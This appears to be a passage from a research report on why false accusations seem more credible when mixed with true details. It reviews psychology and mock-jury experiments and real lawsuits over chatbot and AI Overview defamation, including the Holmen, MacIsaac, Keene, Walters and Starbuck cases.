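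The effect survived a modest incentive, but it was small. Although people bet on nearly two-thirds of the false claims even without the accurate statements, they did not have to think a claim was probably true to bet on it. With a threefold payout, betting makes money on average whenever a claim has more than a one-in-three chance of being true, so someone who thought a claim 40% likely would be right to bet on it. The extra bets made when accurate statements were present may have come from people whose estimate of a claim's chances rose from just under a third to just over it.

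The man choosing an accountant faces a similar calculation, but his threshold is probably lower because he can easily ring another accountant in York. He doesn't need to believe that Ms A committed fraud to pass her over. A 15% suspicion might be enough, and a small amount of carry-over could raise his suspicion to that level.

The team also analyzed only whether people bet, not how much, because most bets were either nothing or the full 10 pence. This was a change from the preregistered analysis, which led to the same conclusion. Nobody outside the team appears to have repeated any of the three experiments.

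### Does it matter which comes first?

Szegőfi found no sign that it matters whether a false claim comes before or after accurate statements. The false claim scored 3.33 after them and 3.34 before them, and the data were nearly eight times as likely if order made no difference as if it did. But two earlier experiments found that order mattered a great deal.

In *The Half-Truth Effect and Its Implications for Sustainability*, Barchetti, Neybert and colleagues (2022) tested Tennyson's line that half-truths are the blackest of lies. They had 383 students rate 61 statements, then chose true ones that students recognised as true and false ones that students recognised as false, whatever their politics. They joined pairs of these statements with "therefore" to make social media posts. One post said that sustainable practices may be costly for businesses, which is true, and therefore that sustainability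 means choosing the environment over people, which is false. Other participants saw the same two statements in reverse order.

In the first experiment, 287 people rated how truthful and honest a post was on a seven-point scale. The second used 425 people and posts about genetically modified crops. It also measured how profound people found meaningless sentences such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty", a trait that psychologists call *bullshit receptivity*. The average ratings were:

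| Post | Sustainability, all participants | Modified crops, low receptivity | Modified crops, high receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, therefore true | 5.3 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| True, therefore false | 5.0 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| False, therefore true | 4.1 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| False, therefore false | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.7 |

In the first experiment, the truth of a post's opening statement mattered, while the truth of its ending made little difference after a true opening and none after a false one. Barchetti and colleagues think that a true opening makes the writer seem credible and the reader more accepting, but they did not measure either effect.

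In the second experiment, the half-truth effect appeared only among people with low receptivity, who are good at recognising nonsense. The paper describes them as more susceptible to the effect, which is misleading because they believed less of everything. They gave the true-then-false posts 3.1, while people with high receptivity gave them 3.8. The effect showed up in the low-receptivity group's ratings because they noticed when a post began with a falsehood. People with high receptivity rated all four kinds of post about the same.

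Barchetti and colleagues asked about the whole post, whereas Szegőfi and colleagues underlined one claim and asked about that. Someone who rates a post 5.0 because its first half is correct may still reject the second half. The word "therefore" also makes the first statement a premise for the second, so a reader has good reason to check the premise first. If it is false, the argument fails even when its conclusion happens to be true. Szegőfi's accurate statements were not premises, and participants had read the entire text before they judged any of it.

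Another reason not to treat the half-truth results as evidence of carry-over is that no participants saw the false statement on its own. Without that comparison, one can't tell whether a true opening raised belief in the post or a false opening lowered it.

Order may matter more when people judge each item as they go. In *From Truth-Oriented to False-Oriented Judgments* (2026), 499 people saw true and false information about health and science, either in runs or in a balanced mix. A run of false items made people more likely to call later items false, apparently by putting them on guard, and also made their judgements more accurate. But these were separate items, not parts of one statement by one source.

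If the chatbot's reply had opened with Ms A's conviction and ended with the rowing club, the predicted effect would therefore depend on how the man read it. If he read to the end and then considered whether she was a fraudster, Szegőfi's results suggest that the order would make little difference. If he judged the whole reply from its first line, the half-truth experiments may be the better guide. To settle this, researchers would need to give readers the same texts, with and without "therefore", and ask some about the whole text and others about the false claim alone.

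### Familiar words are not enough

If fluency explains carry-over, the man's familiarity with Ms A's name and job should by itself make the accusation seem truer. McLennan (2023) tested a very similar idea in *How do people assess the truth of partially-familiar claims*, a master's thesis at the University of Waikato in New Zealand.

In three experiments, people first read 40 trivia statements and rated how interesting they were. Later they read 40 more and marked each one true or false. Some repeated an earlier statement exactly, some were entirely new, and some repeated only a part. Someone who had read "the Nile River flows northwards", for example, might now see "the Nile River is the longest river in Asia". McLennan left out statements that nearly everyone thought true or nearly everyone thought false, so that people would have to rely on their impressions. The next table shows how many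 more "true" answers repetition produced, compared with new statements:

| Experiment | Participants | Typical delay | Whole statement repeated | Part repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 292 | 10 minutes | 25 percentage points | No gain |
| 2 | 208 | 65 hours | 15 percentage points | No gain |
| 3 | 208 | 61 hours | 13 percentage points | No gain |

After ten minutes, people believed partly repeated statements slightly less than new ones. They might have remembered the original statement about the Nile and noticed that the later one was different, so McLennan lengthened the delay to let those memories fade, but the partly repeated statements still had no advantage. The third experiment tested whether fluency works only by contrast. Some people saw the partly repeated statements only among fully repeated ones, and others saw them only among new ones, but this made no difference either.

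These results count against the idea that familiar words alone make a sentence seem true. Repeating "the Nile River" should have made the second sentence easier to read, but people were no more inclined to believe it. McLennan prefers Unkelbach and Rom's referential theory, in which repetition makes a statement more believable only if the reader has already linked its parts in memory. Reading about the direction the Nile flows does not link the Nile to Asia.

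The fit with that theory isn't perfect. Unkelbach and Rom had themselves found that new statements seemed truer when they shared references with earlier ones. Sharing only a subject may not be enough, or the effect may be too small for these experiments to detect. The third could not reliably detect a gain smaller than about seven points. The effect may also have been weaker because half of the test statements were partly familiar. McLennan points out that familiarity may have more influence when it is rarer and so more noticeable.

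In the thesis, McLennan concludes that a "kernel of truth" does not make a claim more believable. This is compatible with Szegőfi because McLennan's participants were familiar with the first statements but had not been told they were true. The statements also came from no particular speaker, so there was no source for participants to start trusting, and the source model predicts no carry-over. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that the man's familiarity with Ms A's job matters less than his seeing the chatbot get it right.

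The man might find the accusation itself a little more persuasive if he saw it again in a second chatbot reply, whatever he thought of the chatbot. In *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, a credible source and an earlier exposure each made statements seem truer, and the two effects added up. But repetition may not have this effect outside trivia tests. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes an experiment in which people saw a false post repeated word for word or in versions reworded by AI. Neither kind of repetition produced a statistically significant rise in belief in the claim.

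Repeating a statement may also make the ideas it suggests more believable. Zhou and Ding reported this effect for inferences, and *Illusory implications* argues for it in incidental exposure to ideas. The effect would do little to make the accusation against Ms A more believable, since being an accountant with two children does not imply having a conviction.

### Small departures from the truth

A liar can also keep the false claim itself close to the facts. *Degrees of deception* (Hameleers, Humprecht and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 1,490 people in Germany in July 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Each participant read a news article about migrants and another about runners, in one of three versions.

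The accurate article on migrants reported that buses had brought refugees to Mannheim and that strict measures had allowed them to keep their distance from one another. In the partly false version, the refugees arrived but stood too close together. In the completely false version, migrants held illegal parties in the city, with barbecues and loud music. The articles on runners ranged from reporting no evidence of a special danger to warning that athletes were risking other people's lives.

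Participants found the partly false articles more credible than the completely false ones and agreed with them more. They were also more likely to believe articles that matched their existing opinions. Fact-checks lowered the credibility of the false articles on both topics but did not change attitudes towards migrants. They worked less well on the partly false versions. In *Covid-19 disinformation*, a short article about the study, Hameleers argues that a link to observable facts makes it harder to show readers which part is deceptive. Szegőfi expects a related difficulty with dressed-up claims, because a fact-checker would also have to deal with the true statements around the lie, and readers may not finish a long correction.

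The study is weaker evidence of carry-over than it seems, because the false claims differed between versions. Holding an illegal party is a more serious accusation than standing too close together, and a less likely one. People might believe the milder accusation more readily even without true facts around it. Hameleers and colleagues acknowledge that the versions may have differed in negativity as well as accuracy. In Ms A's case, a comparable experiment would tell some readers that she once filed a client's accounts late and others that she had defrauded the client. The first group might well be more likely to believe what they were told.

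Still, the study gives reason to worry about less dramatic errors. A chatbot that turned a parking fine into a theft conviction might do more damage than one that called Ms A a murderer, because people would be less likely to question the theft claim.

### Private people, longer delays and higher stakes

None of these experiments asked people to judge whether a named private person had committed a crime. Szegőfi's texts dealt with general knowledge, McLennan used trivia, and Hameleers and colleagues used accusations against groups. Szegőfi's team had also checked beforehand that people found its accurate statements believable. A reader who knows nothing about Ms A would recognise none of the details in her biography, which probably weakens carry-over. The man is closer to the people in the experiments. He also gets nine true details in one reply, and nobody has measured whether carry-over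 keeps growing with that many.

Research on impressions of individuals has mostly addressed other questions. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) found mixed evidence on whether misinformation about a person continues to affect impressions of them after a retraction. That matters to Ms A if the chatbot's maker corrects the error, but it doesn't show whether the true details made the error more believable.

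Little is known about how long carry-over lasts. Participants in the dressing-up experiments gave their ratings straight after reading. A week later, they might have forgotten the claim, or remembered it but forgotten who made it. McLennan cites a 2017 study by Silva and colleagues in which people read statements such as "Most accidents at work occur on Mondays" and later judged versions that contradicted them, with Fridays in place of Mondays. People thought the contradictory versions less true than new statements straight away, but more true after a week. So a half-remembered subject may become more misleading with time, although McLennan found no such effect after almost three days. Szegőfi speculates that a source could use true statements to lead people towards wild beliefs in small steps over a long period, which a single-session experiment can't test.

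The stakes in the experiments were also low. Ten pence is enough to make people consider a claim about biology carefully, but not to make them ring a court about a conviction. Pantazi and colleagues found that high personal stakes may make people less vulnerable to false information. The man has a good deal at stake, because a dishonest accountant could cost him his savings, so he might check the accusation. He might just as easily hire someone else without checking. That choice protects him with little inconvenience to himself, but if the accusation is false, Ms A loses a client without learning why.

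## Mock-jury experiments on small details and accusations

Mock-jury experiments come closer to Ms A's situation than questions about octopuses and rivers do. Participants read or watch a short trial in which a witness accuses or clears someone and also mentions small details that have no bearing on guilt. The researchers vary those details and count how many participants convict.

Unlike participants in Szegőfi's experiments, mock jurors have no way of knowing whether the details are correct, such as whether a customer really bought a can of cola. If the details persuade at all, it is because they are specific. The source model predicts that details a reader can't recognise won't make an accusation more believable, and these experiments can test that prediction.

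### Milk Duds and Diet Pepsi

In the first experiment in *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments* (Bell and Loftus, 1988), participants judged a civil case in which a car had hit a pedestrian and the two parties gave conflicting accounts. The amount of detail on each side affected whom participants believed and how they divided the blame. In a second experiment, about a robbery and murder, detail from the prosecution's eyewitness affected judgements of guilt. Some participants said the more detailed witness must have a better memory for both the trivia and the culprit.

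The pair published two more experiments in 1989 and called the effect *trivial persuasion*. Cutler and Penrod (1995) describe both in *Trial counsel, the eyewitness, and the defendant*. In the first, 302 students read about a trial with an eyewitness on each side. A witness either mentioned "a few store items" or specified a box of Milk Duds sweets and a can of Diet Pepsi. When the prosecution witness gave such details, 33% of the students convicted, compared with 21% when she did not. Details from the defence witness lowered convictions from 31% to 23%, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. It made no difference whether the details concerned the culprit or somebody else, so the students had probably formed a general opinion of the witness.

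In the second experiment, with 122 students, the prosecution witness was always vague. The defence witness, who said that the defendant was not the culprit, either named the items that the culprit had dropped or did not. In some versions a lawyer also asked the prosecution witness about the items, and she replied that she couldn't remember them. The conviction rates were:

| Prosecution witness | Defence witness names the items | Defence witness is vague |
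|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks her about the items | 31% | 25% |
| She says she can't remember them | 6% | 47% |

In *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, Bell notes that the difference in the first row was not statistically significant. He thinks jurors infer that a witness who remembers the sweets probably remembers the face too, but that this helps her side only when jurors learn that the other witness has forgotten the sweets. The ratings fit his explanation, since students rated the defence witness's memory for the culprit's face higher when she named the items.

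The gap between 6% and 47% probably exaggerates the effect. If the four groups were equal in size, those percentages represent about two people and 14. About half of the gap comes from the vague version, in which convictions rose from 25% to 47% when the prosecution witness admitted she had forgotten the items. Trivial persuasion doesn't explain why forgetting them would help the prosecution. The students may have liked her candour, or the rise may be due to chance. Compared with the two groups in the first row, the detailed defence witness reduced convictions by 19 to 25 percentage points, which is still a large effect for a detail as minor as a box of sweets.

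### Attempts to repeat the result

Heath, Grannemann and colleagues (1997), in *Effects of Detail in Eyewitness Testimony on Decisions by Mock Jurors*, first had 50 students list or rate the things people typically buy in a convenience store. Another 283 then read about a convenience store robbery in which two eyewitnesses contradicted each other. Giving details improved a witness's ratings when the opposing witness gave none, whether the purchases described were typical or unusual. Under the source model, an unusual purchase should help less because a listener finds it less likely, but buying something odd in a shop is still plausible.

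Bell reports that in four other studies, which he published with J. B. Jones in 1994, minor details had no statistically significant effect on how honest people thought someone was. His explanation could still be right, because a witness with a poor memory can be honest. A master's thesis from the same year, *The Influence of Perceived Memory and Perceived Confidence of Eyewitnesses* (Jones, 1994), is harder to reconcile with it. The thesis found that trivial detail did not affect judgments of the defendant's guilt or of the witness's accuracy, competence or consistency. The thesis and the four studies may overlap, since the same Jones seems to have worked on both.

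Several of the positive results come from trials in which two witnesses contradicted each other and one was visibly more detailed, so details may work mainly as a tie-breaker. The man reading about Ms A has only one account unless he asks her. She would tell him that she has never been on trial, but if he asked what she was doing in the spring of 2019, she might well not remember. The chatbot's account would then be the more detailed of the two, like that of the witness who named the sweets.

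Mock trials also differ greatly from real ones. Most participants are students who read a summary and decide alone, with nobody's liberty at stake. In *The Limited Diagnosticity of Criminal Trials*, Simon (2011) acknowledges the criticism that researchers have rarely checked such simulations against real trials. He replies that findings deserve weight when they recur across different methods, materials and groups of people. The trivial persuasion effect has not yet been replicated that widely.

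Some of this artificiality doesn't matter in the man's case, because he also reads a short text and decides alone. But he needs much less evidence than a juror does, so an experiment that records only verdicts could miss a change in belief large enough to make Ms A lose a client.

### Does remembering the sweets mean remembering the face?

Witnesses who remember small details better are apparently no more likely to identify the right person. Bell cites a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe in which people who identified a culprit correctly had less accurate memories of peripheral details. Cutler, Penrod and Martens (1987) found the same thing in *The Reliability of Eyewitness Identification*. They showed people a video of a robbery, asked them to pick the robber from a line-up, and tested whether they remembered how many people the victim had dealt with beforehand, the colour of the victim's sweater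 and which hand held the gun. People who remembered these details better tended to be worse at identifying the robber, with a correlation of −0.21.

That relationship is weak, accounting for about 4% of the variation in accuracy. Part of it may arise because people who remembered more details were also more willing to pick somebody, which was always wrong in the half of the line-ups where the robber was absent. But attention probably matters too, because witnesses who look at objects have less time to look at the robber's face. Before the video, the researchers told some people to study the faces and others to study the objects. Of those who studied faces, 44% later gave the right answer at the line-up, compared with 28% of those who studied objects.

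Mock jurors also rely on a witness's confidence. Cutler, Penrod and colleagues showed a videotaped robbery trial to 321 students and 129 former jurors, varying ten features of the evidence, including the robber's disguise, the delay before the line-up and the fairness of the line-up. Only the witness's stated confidence had an appreciable overall effect. When she said she was 100% confident, 67% of participants convicted, compared with 60% when she said she was 80% confident. Participants could recall most of the other evidence afterwards, so they hadn't simply missed it. Yet confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. In a review of 40 experiments cited by Cutler and colleagues, its average correlation with accurate identification was only 0.25.

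### A chatbot has no memory of the event

A witness's small details and her accusation come from the same few minutes in the same shop, so it is reasonable to wonder whether someone who noticed one thing also noticed the other, even if the answer turns out to be no. A chatbot did not observe the events it describes, so no shared observation connects its true details to its accusation.

A jailhouse informant, a prisoner who testifies that another prisoner confessed to him, is more comparable to a chatbot than an eyewitness is, because he too supports an accusation with details that he may have learned from somewhere other than a confession. In *The role of ulterior motives, inconsistencies, and details*, mock jurors convicted less often when they heard an alternative explanation for the alleged crime details or when the informant's evidence was inconsistent. Both had more influence on jurors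 who thought the informant wanted a shorter sentence. A chatbot has no such motive, so its readers have less to prompt them to ask where else the details could have come from.

### When a small detail turns out to be wrong

Suppose the chatbot had said Ms A has three children, and the man knew she has two. Lawyers rely on mistakes like this when they cross-examine witnesses. According to Cutler and Penrod, Wells and Leippe found that jurors believed a witness less after a cross-examination that exposed errors about peripheral details, even though witnesses who made such errors were slightly more likely to have identified the right person.

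Berman, Narby and Cutler (1995), in *Effects of Inconsistent Eyewitness Statements on Mock-Jurors' Evaluations of the Eyewitness*, compared contradictions of two kinds. In a 25-minute video, a bank teller gave evidence about a robbery, and a lawyer showed that she had earlier said something different. Some contradictions concerned the robber's appearance, such as his sunglasses and the colour of his jacket. Others concerned his car, what he was carrying and who else was in the bank. Each version had 25 viewers:

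| What the witness contradicted herself about | Her credibility (0 to 6) | Convictions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.12 | 32% |
| The robber's appearance | 1.96 | 12% |
| The surroundings | 1.88 | 20% |
| Both | 0.88 | 8% |

Contradictions about the surroundings damaged the witness's credibility as much as contradictions about the robber did, but had less effect on the verdict. With the groups combined, contradictions about the robber lowered convictions from 26% to 10%, and those about the surroundings lowered them from 22% to 14%. Only the first drop was statistically significant, but with 50 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop of eight points.

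*Effects of Inconsistencies in Eyewitness Testimony on Mock-Juror Decisionmaking*, a doctoral dissertation (Berman, 1995), used a longer trial and 300 people, 100 of them members of the public. Berman and Cutler (1996) published the results in *Effects of Inconsistencies in Eyewitness Testimony on Mock-Juror Decision Making*. When the witness was consistent, 69% convicted. When she contradicted herself on four points, such as whether the robber wore a gold chain, 20% did. In a third group, 37% convicted after hearing her mention the chain and three other things for the first time in court, and hearing the lawyer ask why she had never mentioned them before. These extra details lowered the conviction rate, the reverse of trivial persuasion, presumably because the lawyer had given jurors a reason to wonder where they came from.

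A single contradiction may not be enough to discredit a witness. In a 1986 experiment by Lindsay and colleagues, which Cutler and Penrod also describe, a witness first called the culprit blonde and then identified a dark-haired woman. Half of the participants convicted, compared with 43% when the witness was consistent. The experiment had only 60 participants, so the slightly higher conviction rate after the contradiction means little.

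A chatbot's slip is more informative than a human witness's slip about a briefcase, which is weak evidence about whether she recognised the thief. If the chatbot gets the number of children wrong, that suggests it fills gaps by guessing, and the man should worry that the claim about fraud is also a guess. In the earlier example with three kinds of chatbot, one wrong detail rules out all but the kind that tosses a coin about everything. But a reader who knows only three facts about Ms A can catch errors only in those three. The man could also ask the same question in a new conversation and look for contradictions, which would expose a chatbot that guesses differently each time.

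### Admitting doubt about a detail

The damage an error does to a witness's credibility depends on how confident the witness sounded. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on this. The Psychologist, a magazine, describes one in which participants heard from two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one not. Participants at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible.

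A witness who had hedged the mistaken detail lost less credibility. Tenney and colleagues argue that people judge calibration, or how well a witness's confidence matches her accuracy. On their account, an error she had flagged as doubtful shows that she can tell what she remembers well from what she doesn't, while a confident error casts doubt on everything else she was confident about. In further experiments by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, people chose between two opposing witnesses, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom they believed. People seem to learn to judge calibration. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited badly calibrated informants, but children aged five and six did not, though they considered confidence and accuracy separately.

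Hedging could harm Ms A. If the chatbot had written "she may have three children" and then stated flatly that a court convicted her of fraud, the man would forgive the mistake about the children because it was hedged. He might also conclude that the chatbot hedges whenever it is unsure, and so assume that the fraud claim had been checked. Hedging a peripheral detail therefore helps only if the chatbot would also have hedged the central claim. This is an inference from experiments with human witnesses, and readers may treat a hedged AI answer differently.

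Early confidence can also affect how jurors judge a witness. In *The dark side of easy questions*, Lewandowsky describes work by Michael and Garry in which witnesses answered the same questions in different orders. Witnesses who began with the easy questions were more confident at the start, and jurors trusted their accuracy more. A biography that opens with a home town and a university has a similar structure, but when a chatbot states everything in the same flat tone, readers see no change in confidence.

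### Labelling a false claim as false

A developer might let the chatbot keep the accusation but attach a warning to it, and research on discredited witnesses makes this look promising. Cutler and Penrod collected seven experiments that presented the same case with no eyewitness, with an eyewitness, or with an eyewitness whom the other side had discredited. Conviction rates averaged 29%, 53% and 32%, respectively. In a 1974 experiment by Loftus, the discredited witness was almost as persuasive as one who had not been discredited, but most later experiments found that jurors heavily discounted such a witness.

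But those jurors had one witness to disregard, while a reader of a biography has to separate one doubtful statement from the sound ones around it. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, tested a task of this kind with French-speaking students in Brussels. In the first experiment, 74 students listened to a man and a woman take turns reading reports of two crimes. The researchers told the students beforehand that all of one reader's statements were true and all of the other's were false, with the false ones taken from unrelated cases. The seven false statements made one crime sound worse and the other milder.

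The students then judged how dangerous each criminal was and how long his prison sentence should be, among other things. They were about half a standard deviation harsher on the man whom the false statements had made look worse. In a memory test, they mistook false statements for true ones more often than true ones for false, even though the researchers had just reminded them which speaker to believe. Students who misremembered more false statements as true tended to show a larger gap between their judgements of the two men.

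According to an earlier theory, people believe whatever they understand and need spare attention to reject it afterwards. To test this, half of the students had to count forms of the verb *avoir* ("to have") as they listened. Counting made their memory worse in general but did not increase the influence of the false statements, so full attention did not protect students against them. The bias appeared again when 43 students read the reports with true statements in green and false ones in red, and once more when true and false statements were equally common. Students more often mistook entirely new statements for false ones than for true ones, so they were not just calling everything true.

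In the fourth experiment, students instead read a short summary of each crime and then saw further statements one at a time, each with "true" or "false" printed beneath it. Overall, they no longer mistook false statements for true ones more often than the reverse. A smaller bias remained for neutral statements, but students were good at remembering the labels on statements that made a crime seem worse or milder. Pantazi and colleagues suggest either that a separate label is easier to remember along with its statement, or that a connected story makes its false parts seem truer, as Unkelbach and Rom's theory would predict.

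None of the four experiments measures carry-over, because nobody saw the false statements without the true ones. In the fourth, each crime now had both kinds of false statement, so the researchers could not check whether a well-remembered label stops a false claim from affecting the sentence, which limits what the experiment can show about warnings. The fourth also differed from the others in more than layout. A firmer test of layout would give two groups the same statements, with one group reading them as a story and the other as a list.

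Still, the results are a reason not to put a warning in the middle of a paragraph. If the chatbot wrote that Ms A is an accountant in York, was convicted of fraud according to unconfirmed reports, and is treasurer of a rowing club, the man might remember the fraud and forget that it was unconfirmed. He also has less reason to dismiss the claim than the students had, because they knew the statements were false. Putting the accusation on a separate line with its own label would probably do less harm. If the accusation has no source, leaving it out is safer still, because even if he remembered the warning perfectly, he would still think there was something to worry about.

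## Real cases of chatbots mixing true details with false accusations

The case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen combines the same elements as the invented biography of Ms A. Holmen is a private citizen from Trondheim, Norway, who has never been accused of a crime. When he asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?", it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. noyb, an Austrian organisation that brings privacy cases, reproduces the reply in full in the *Complaint* (2025) it filed on his behalf.

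The false story was correctly set in Trondheim, and its two victims and one survivor add up to three sons, which is how many Holmen has. According to the complaint, the two victims were also about as far apart in age as his real sons, but noyb blacked out the real age gap, so outsiders can't check this. heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, an article on a German technology news site, goes further than the complaint and reports that the children's ages were right too.

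In noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), a statement published with the complaint, Holmen said that some people think "there is no smoke without fire". He was most scared that someone could read the reply and believe it.

The source model suggests that the people most likely to believe the story are those who know Holmen slightly, such as a former colleague who would recognise the true details but know too little to rule out the crime. A stranger in Oslo would not recognise the details, and his close friends would know that the boys were alive. The complaint doesn't mention anyone else who received the reply. It refers only to the harm that would follow if the story leaked in his community.

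noyb complained to Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority, on 20 March 2025. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's main privacy law, requires companies to keep personal data accurate, and noyb argued that the invented murders broke that rule. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model, and it suggested a fine. Holmen had already written to OpenAI himself and received what the complaint calls a "template-answer". OpenAI's response to the press, quoted by Davies, in *OpenAI faces European privacy complaint*, was that the case concerned a version of ChatGPT to which it had since added web search. noyb accepts that ChatGPT no longer repeats the story, but it argues that the false information may still be somewhere in the model.

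The complaint had also argued that Norway should handle the case because OpenAI's small Dublin office had no real authority over the model. noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) records that the case went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission instead. Twenty months after the filing, noyb still listed the case as pending, and the last entry in its log was from June 2025.

### Where did the true details come from?

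The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* gives reasons to doubt that ChatGPT learned the true details in its story from training, as most readers probably assumed. noyb released a screenshot of only one reply, and it told The Decoder that Holmen had earlier asked about his brother and discussed other things in the same chat. If he had mentioned Trondheim or his sons, ChatGPT could have been repeating what he told it. noyb also said that ChatGPT's memory function was off. But that function recalls information from previous chats, so turning it off would not stop ChatGPT from using earlier messages in the current one.

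noyb said that other people's accounts could produce the same false story, which would count strongly against Holmen's own messages as the source, but it did not share the evidence. The Decoder tried ChatGPT and four other chatbots and could not get the story from any of them. That failure is weak evidence either way, because OpenAI had changed ChatGPT by then and the other four are different systems.

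The details could also have been right by chance. Suppose that a model inventing a crime by a Norwegian father sets it in Trondheim one time in ten, gives him three children one time in four, and makes all three boys one time in eight. The first two figures are guesses, but together the three mean that about one invented story in 320 would fit Holmen's family. A match would be a remarkable coincidence for one particular man, but if ChatGPT has invented crimes for many hundreds of people, it is unsurprising that one of them would find a story that fits. Someone who recognises his own family is also more likely to call a lawyer than someone whose story has the wrong town and children.

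Holmen was in more danger if the details came from the chatbot's training, because anyone who asked about him might have seen them. If they came from his own messages, the chatbot would probably have got some of them wrong when a former colleague asked the same question in a new chat, and the colleague would have had less reason to believe the accusation.

### Real offences, wrong person

Ashley MacIsaac, a well-known fiddler from Cape Breton in Canada, was due to play for the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, on 19 December 2025. According to Muskoka Radio, members of the public complained after seeing an AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results. It falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. The First Nation confronted him with the summary and cancelled the concert.

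rdnewsNOW's *Alleged defamation* (2026) reports that MacIsaac said the claims came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname. Joining true facts about two people with the same name into one false account is called *namesake merging*. It can make checking harder, because someone who searched for "MacIsaac" and the offence might have found real news reports about the other man and taken them as confirmation.

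This case is the closest to the man's choice of an accountant, because the organisers could also act on a suspicion without being sure. They later apologised publicly, and MacIsaac, unlike Ms A, found out why he had lost the work. He said he was afraid for his safety when he went on stage a few days later.

The MacIsaac case doesn't show that true details about him made the accusation believable. The organisers already knew who he was, and they may have trusted Google because of years of useful searches, regardless of the true details in the summary. An accusation this serious might have led them to cancel even without those details.

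Google made a similar mistake with two publishing companies in Munich. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* explains that Google's autocomplete suggested adding the word "scam" to searches for one of the companies, and people who searched for this saw an AI Overview that falsely accused it of dubious business practices. The system had confused the publishers with other companies suspected of fraud. Malwarebytes' *Google can be liable for false AI Overviews, court rules* (2026) adds that the articles linked in the summaries did not support the claims.

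### Right people, wrong roles

A model can also name the right person and the right crime but get the connection between them wrong. Microsoft's Copilot falsely presented Martin Bernklau, a court reporter, as the culprit in crimes he had only written about. The Decoder mentions the case briefly and doesn't report whether anyone believed the accusation. A reader who looked him up would have found his name beside those crimes repeatedly, because he wrote the articles.

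James Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he helped the FBI gather evidence in prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, and his memoir about it became the television series *Black Bird*. According to his lawsuit, Google's AI Overviews stated in May and June 2025 that Keene was serving a life sentence, in one version for murdering three women. This was false. The judge's summary of the case, quoted in Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), doesn't explain the error, but the system may have confused Keene with Hall.

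Each of these Overviews linked to a real Wikipedia page, which did not contain the false claims. Like a correct home town in a biography, the link was a true element that made the rest look researched. Family members, friends and acquaintances of Keene saw two of the summaries. The ruling doesn't mention whether any of them believed the claims, and those who had seen him recently would have known he was not in prison.

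Keene amended his complaint in October 2026, and some of the newer statements in it are closer to the truth. *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a small site that follows such cases, quotes one from September 2026 about a ten-year sentence for "a marijuana and weapons conspiracy". Keene did receive a ten-year sentence for a drug conspiracy, but the complaint maintains that nobody ever charged him with a weapons offence. Anyone who meets Keene can see that he isn't serving a life sentence, but a reader who knows about his drug conviction has little reason to question an extra charge.

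### Real organisations, invented accusations

Mark Walters is an American radio host and a spokesperson for the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the foundation, and it falsely said that Walters had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. The foundation, the lawsuit and Walters's connection with the group were all real.

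Riehl, who was on the foundation's board, found the claim suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that it was false, according to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. He is a poor guide to how other readers would react. In Szegőfi's simulations, true details added less to a false claim's believability when readers were already certain that it was false, and few people who ask about a stranger know the organisation involved as well as a board member does.

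The case of Robby Starbuck, a US conservative activist, is almost the reverse, because some of the details surrounding the accusations were also false, including an ex-wife who doesn't exist. Anyone who knew his family could have spotted that mistake and distrusted the rest. His lawsuit lists 22 false statements about him that Google's AI tools allegedly produced between August and October 2025, many of them accusations of sexual offences. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), the judge's opinion in the case, notes that Google does not argue that any of them are true.

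Two people allegedly approached Starbuck about what they had read. One asked whether there really were assault allegations against him. The other "expressed belief" that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, which is also false. This is the only report in these cases of a reader saying outright that they believed the AI's claim. Starbuck hasn't identified either person, and nobody has questioned them under oath. If the report is accurate, the second person's belief fits representativeness at least as well as carry-over, because a riot by supporters of Donald Trump sounds like something a conservative activist might have joined.

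Starbuck had earlier sued Meta because its chatbot also falsely placed him at the Capitol, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports. He later dropped that suit. If both chatbots were making the claim at the same time, a careful reader who checked one against the other would have found that they agreed. That agreement might have been weak evidence, because the two language models may have learned from much of the same text.

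### How far the cases can be trusted as evidence

These cases show that AI systems combine true details with serious false accusations and that people can lose work as a result, but they don't show how often this happens. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who collects such lawsuits in Reason's *Large Libel Models*, described two of them as the eighth and ninth in US courts by his count. That is very few compared with how often people use chatbots, but a lawsuit requires a victim who finds out, can afford a lawyer and is willing to have the accusation repeated in public.

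These cases may also be a poor guide to what happens to private citizens, because most of them involve public figures. Holmen is a private citizen, but MacIsaac, Keene, Walters and Starbuck all had public careers before the accusations. More has been written about public figures, so a model has more true material to mix with a false claim, and they are more likely to hear about the claim from a stranger or an organiser.

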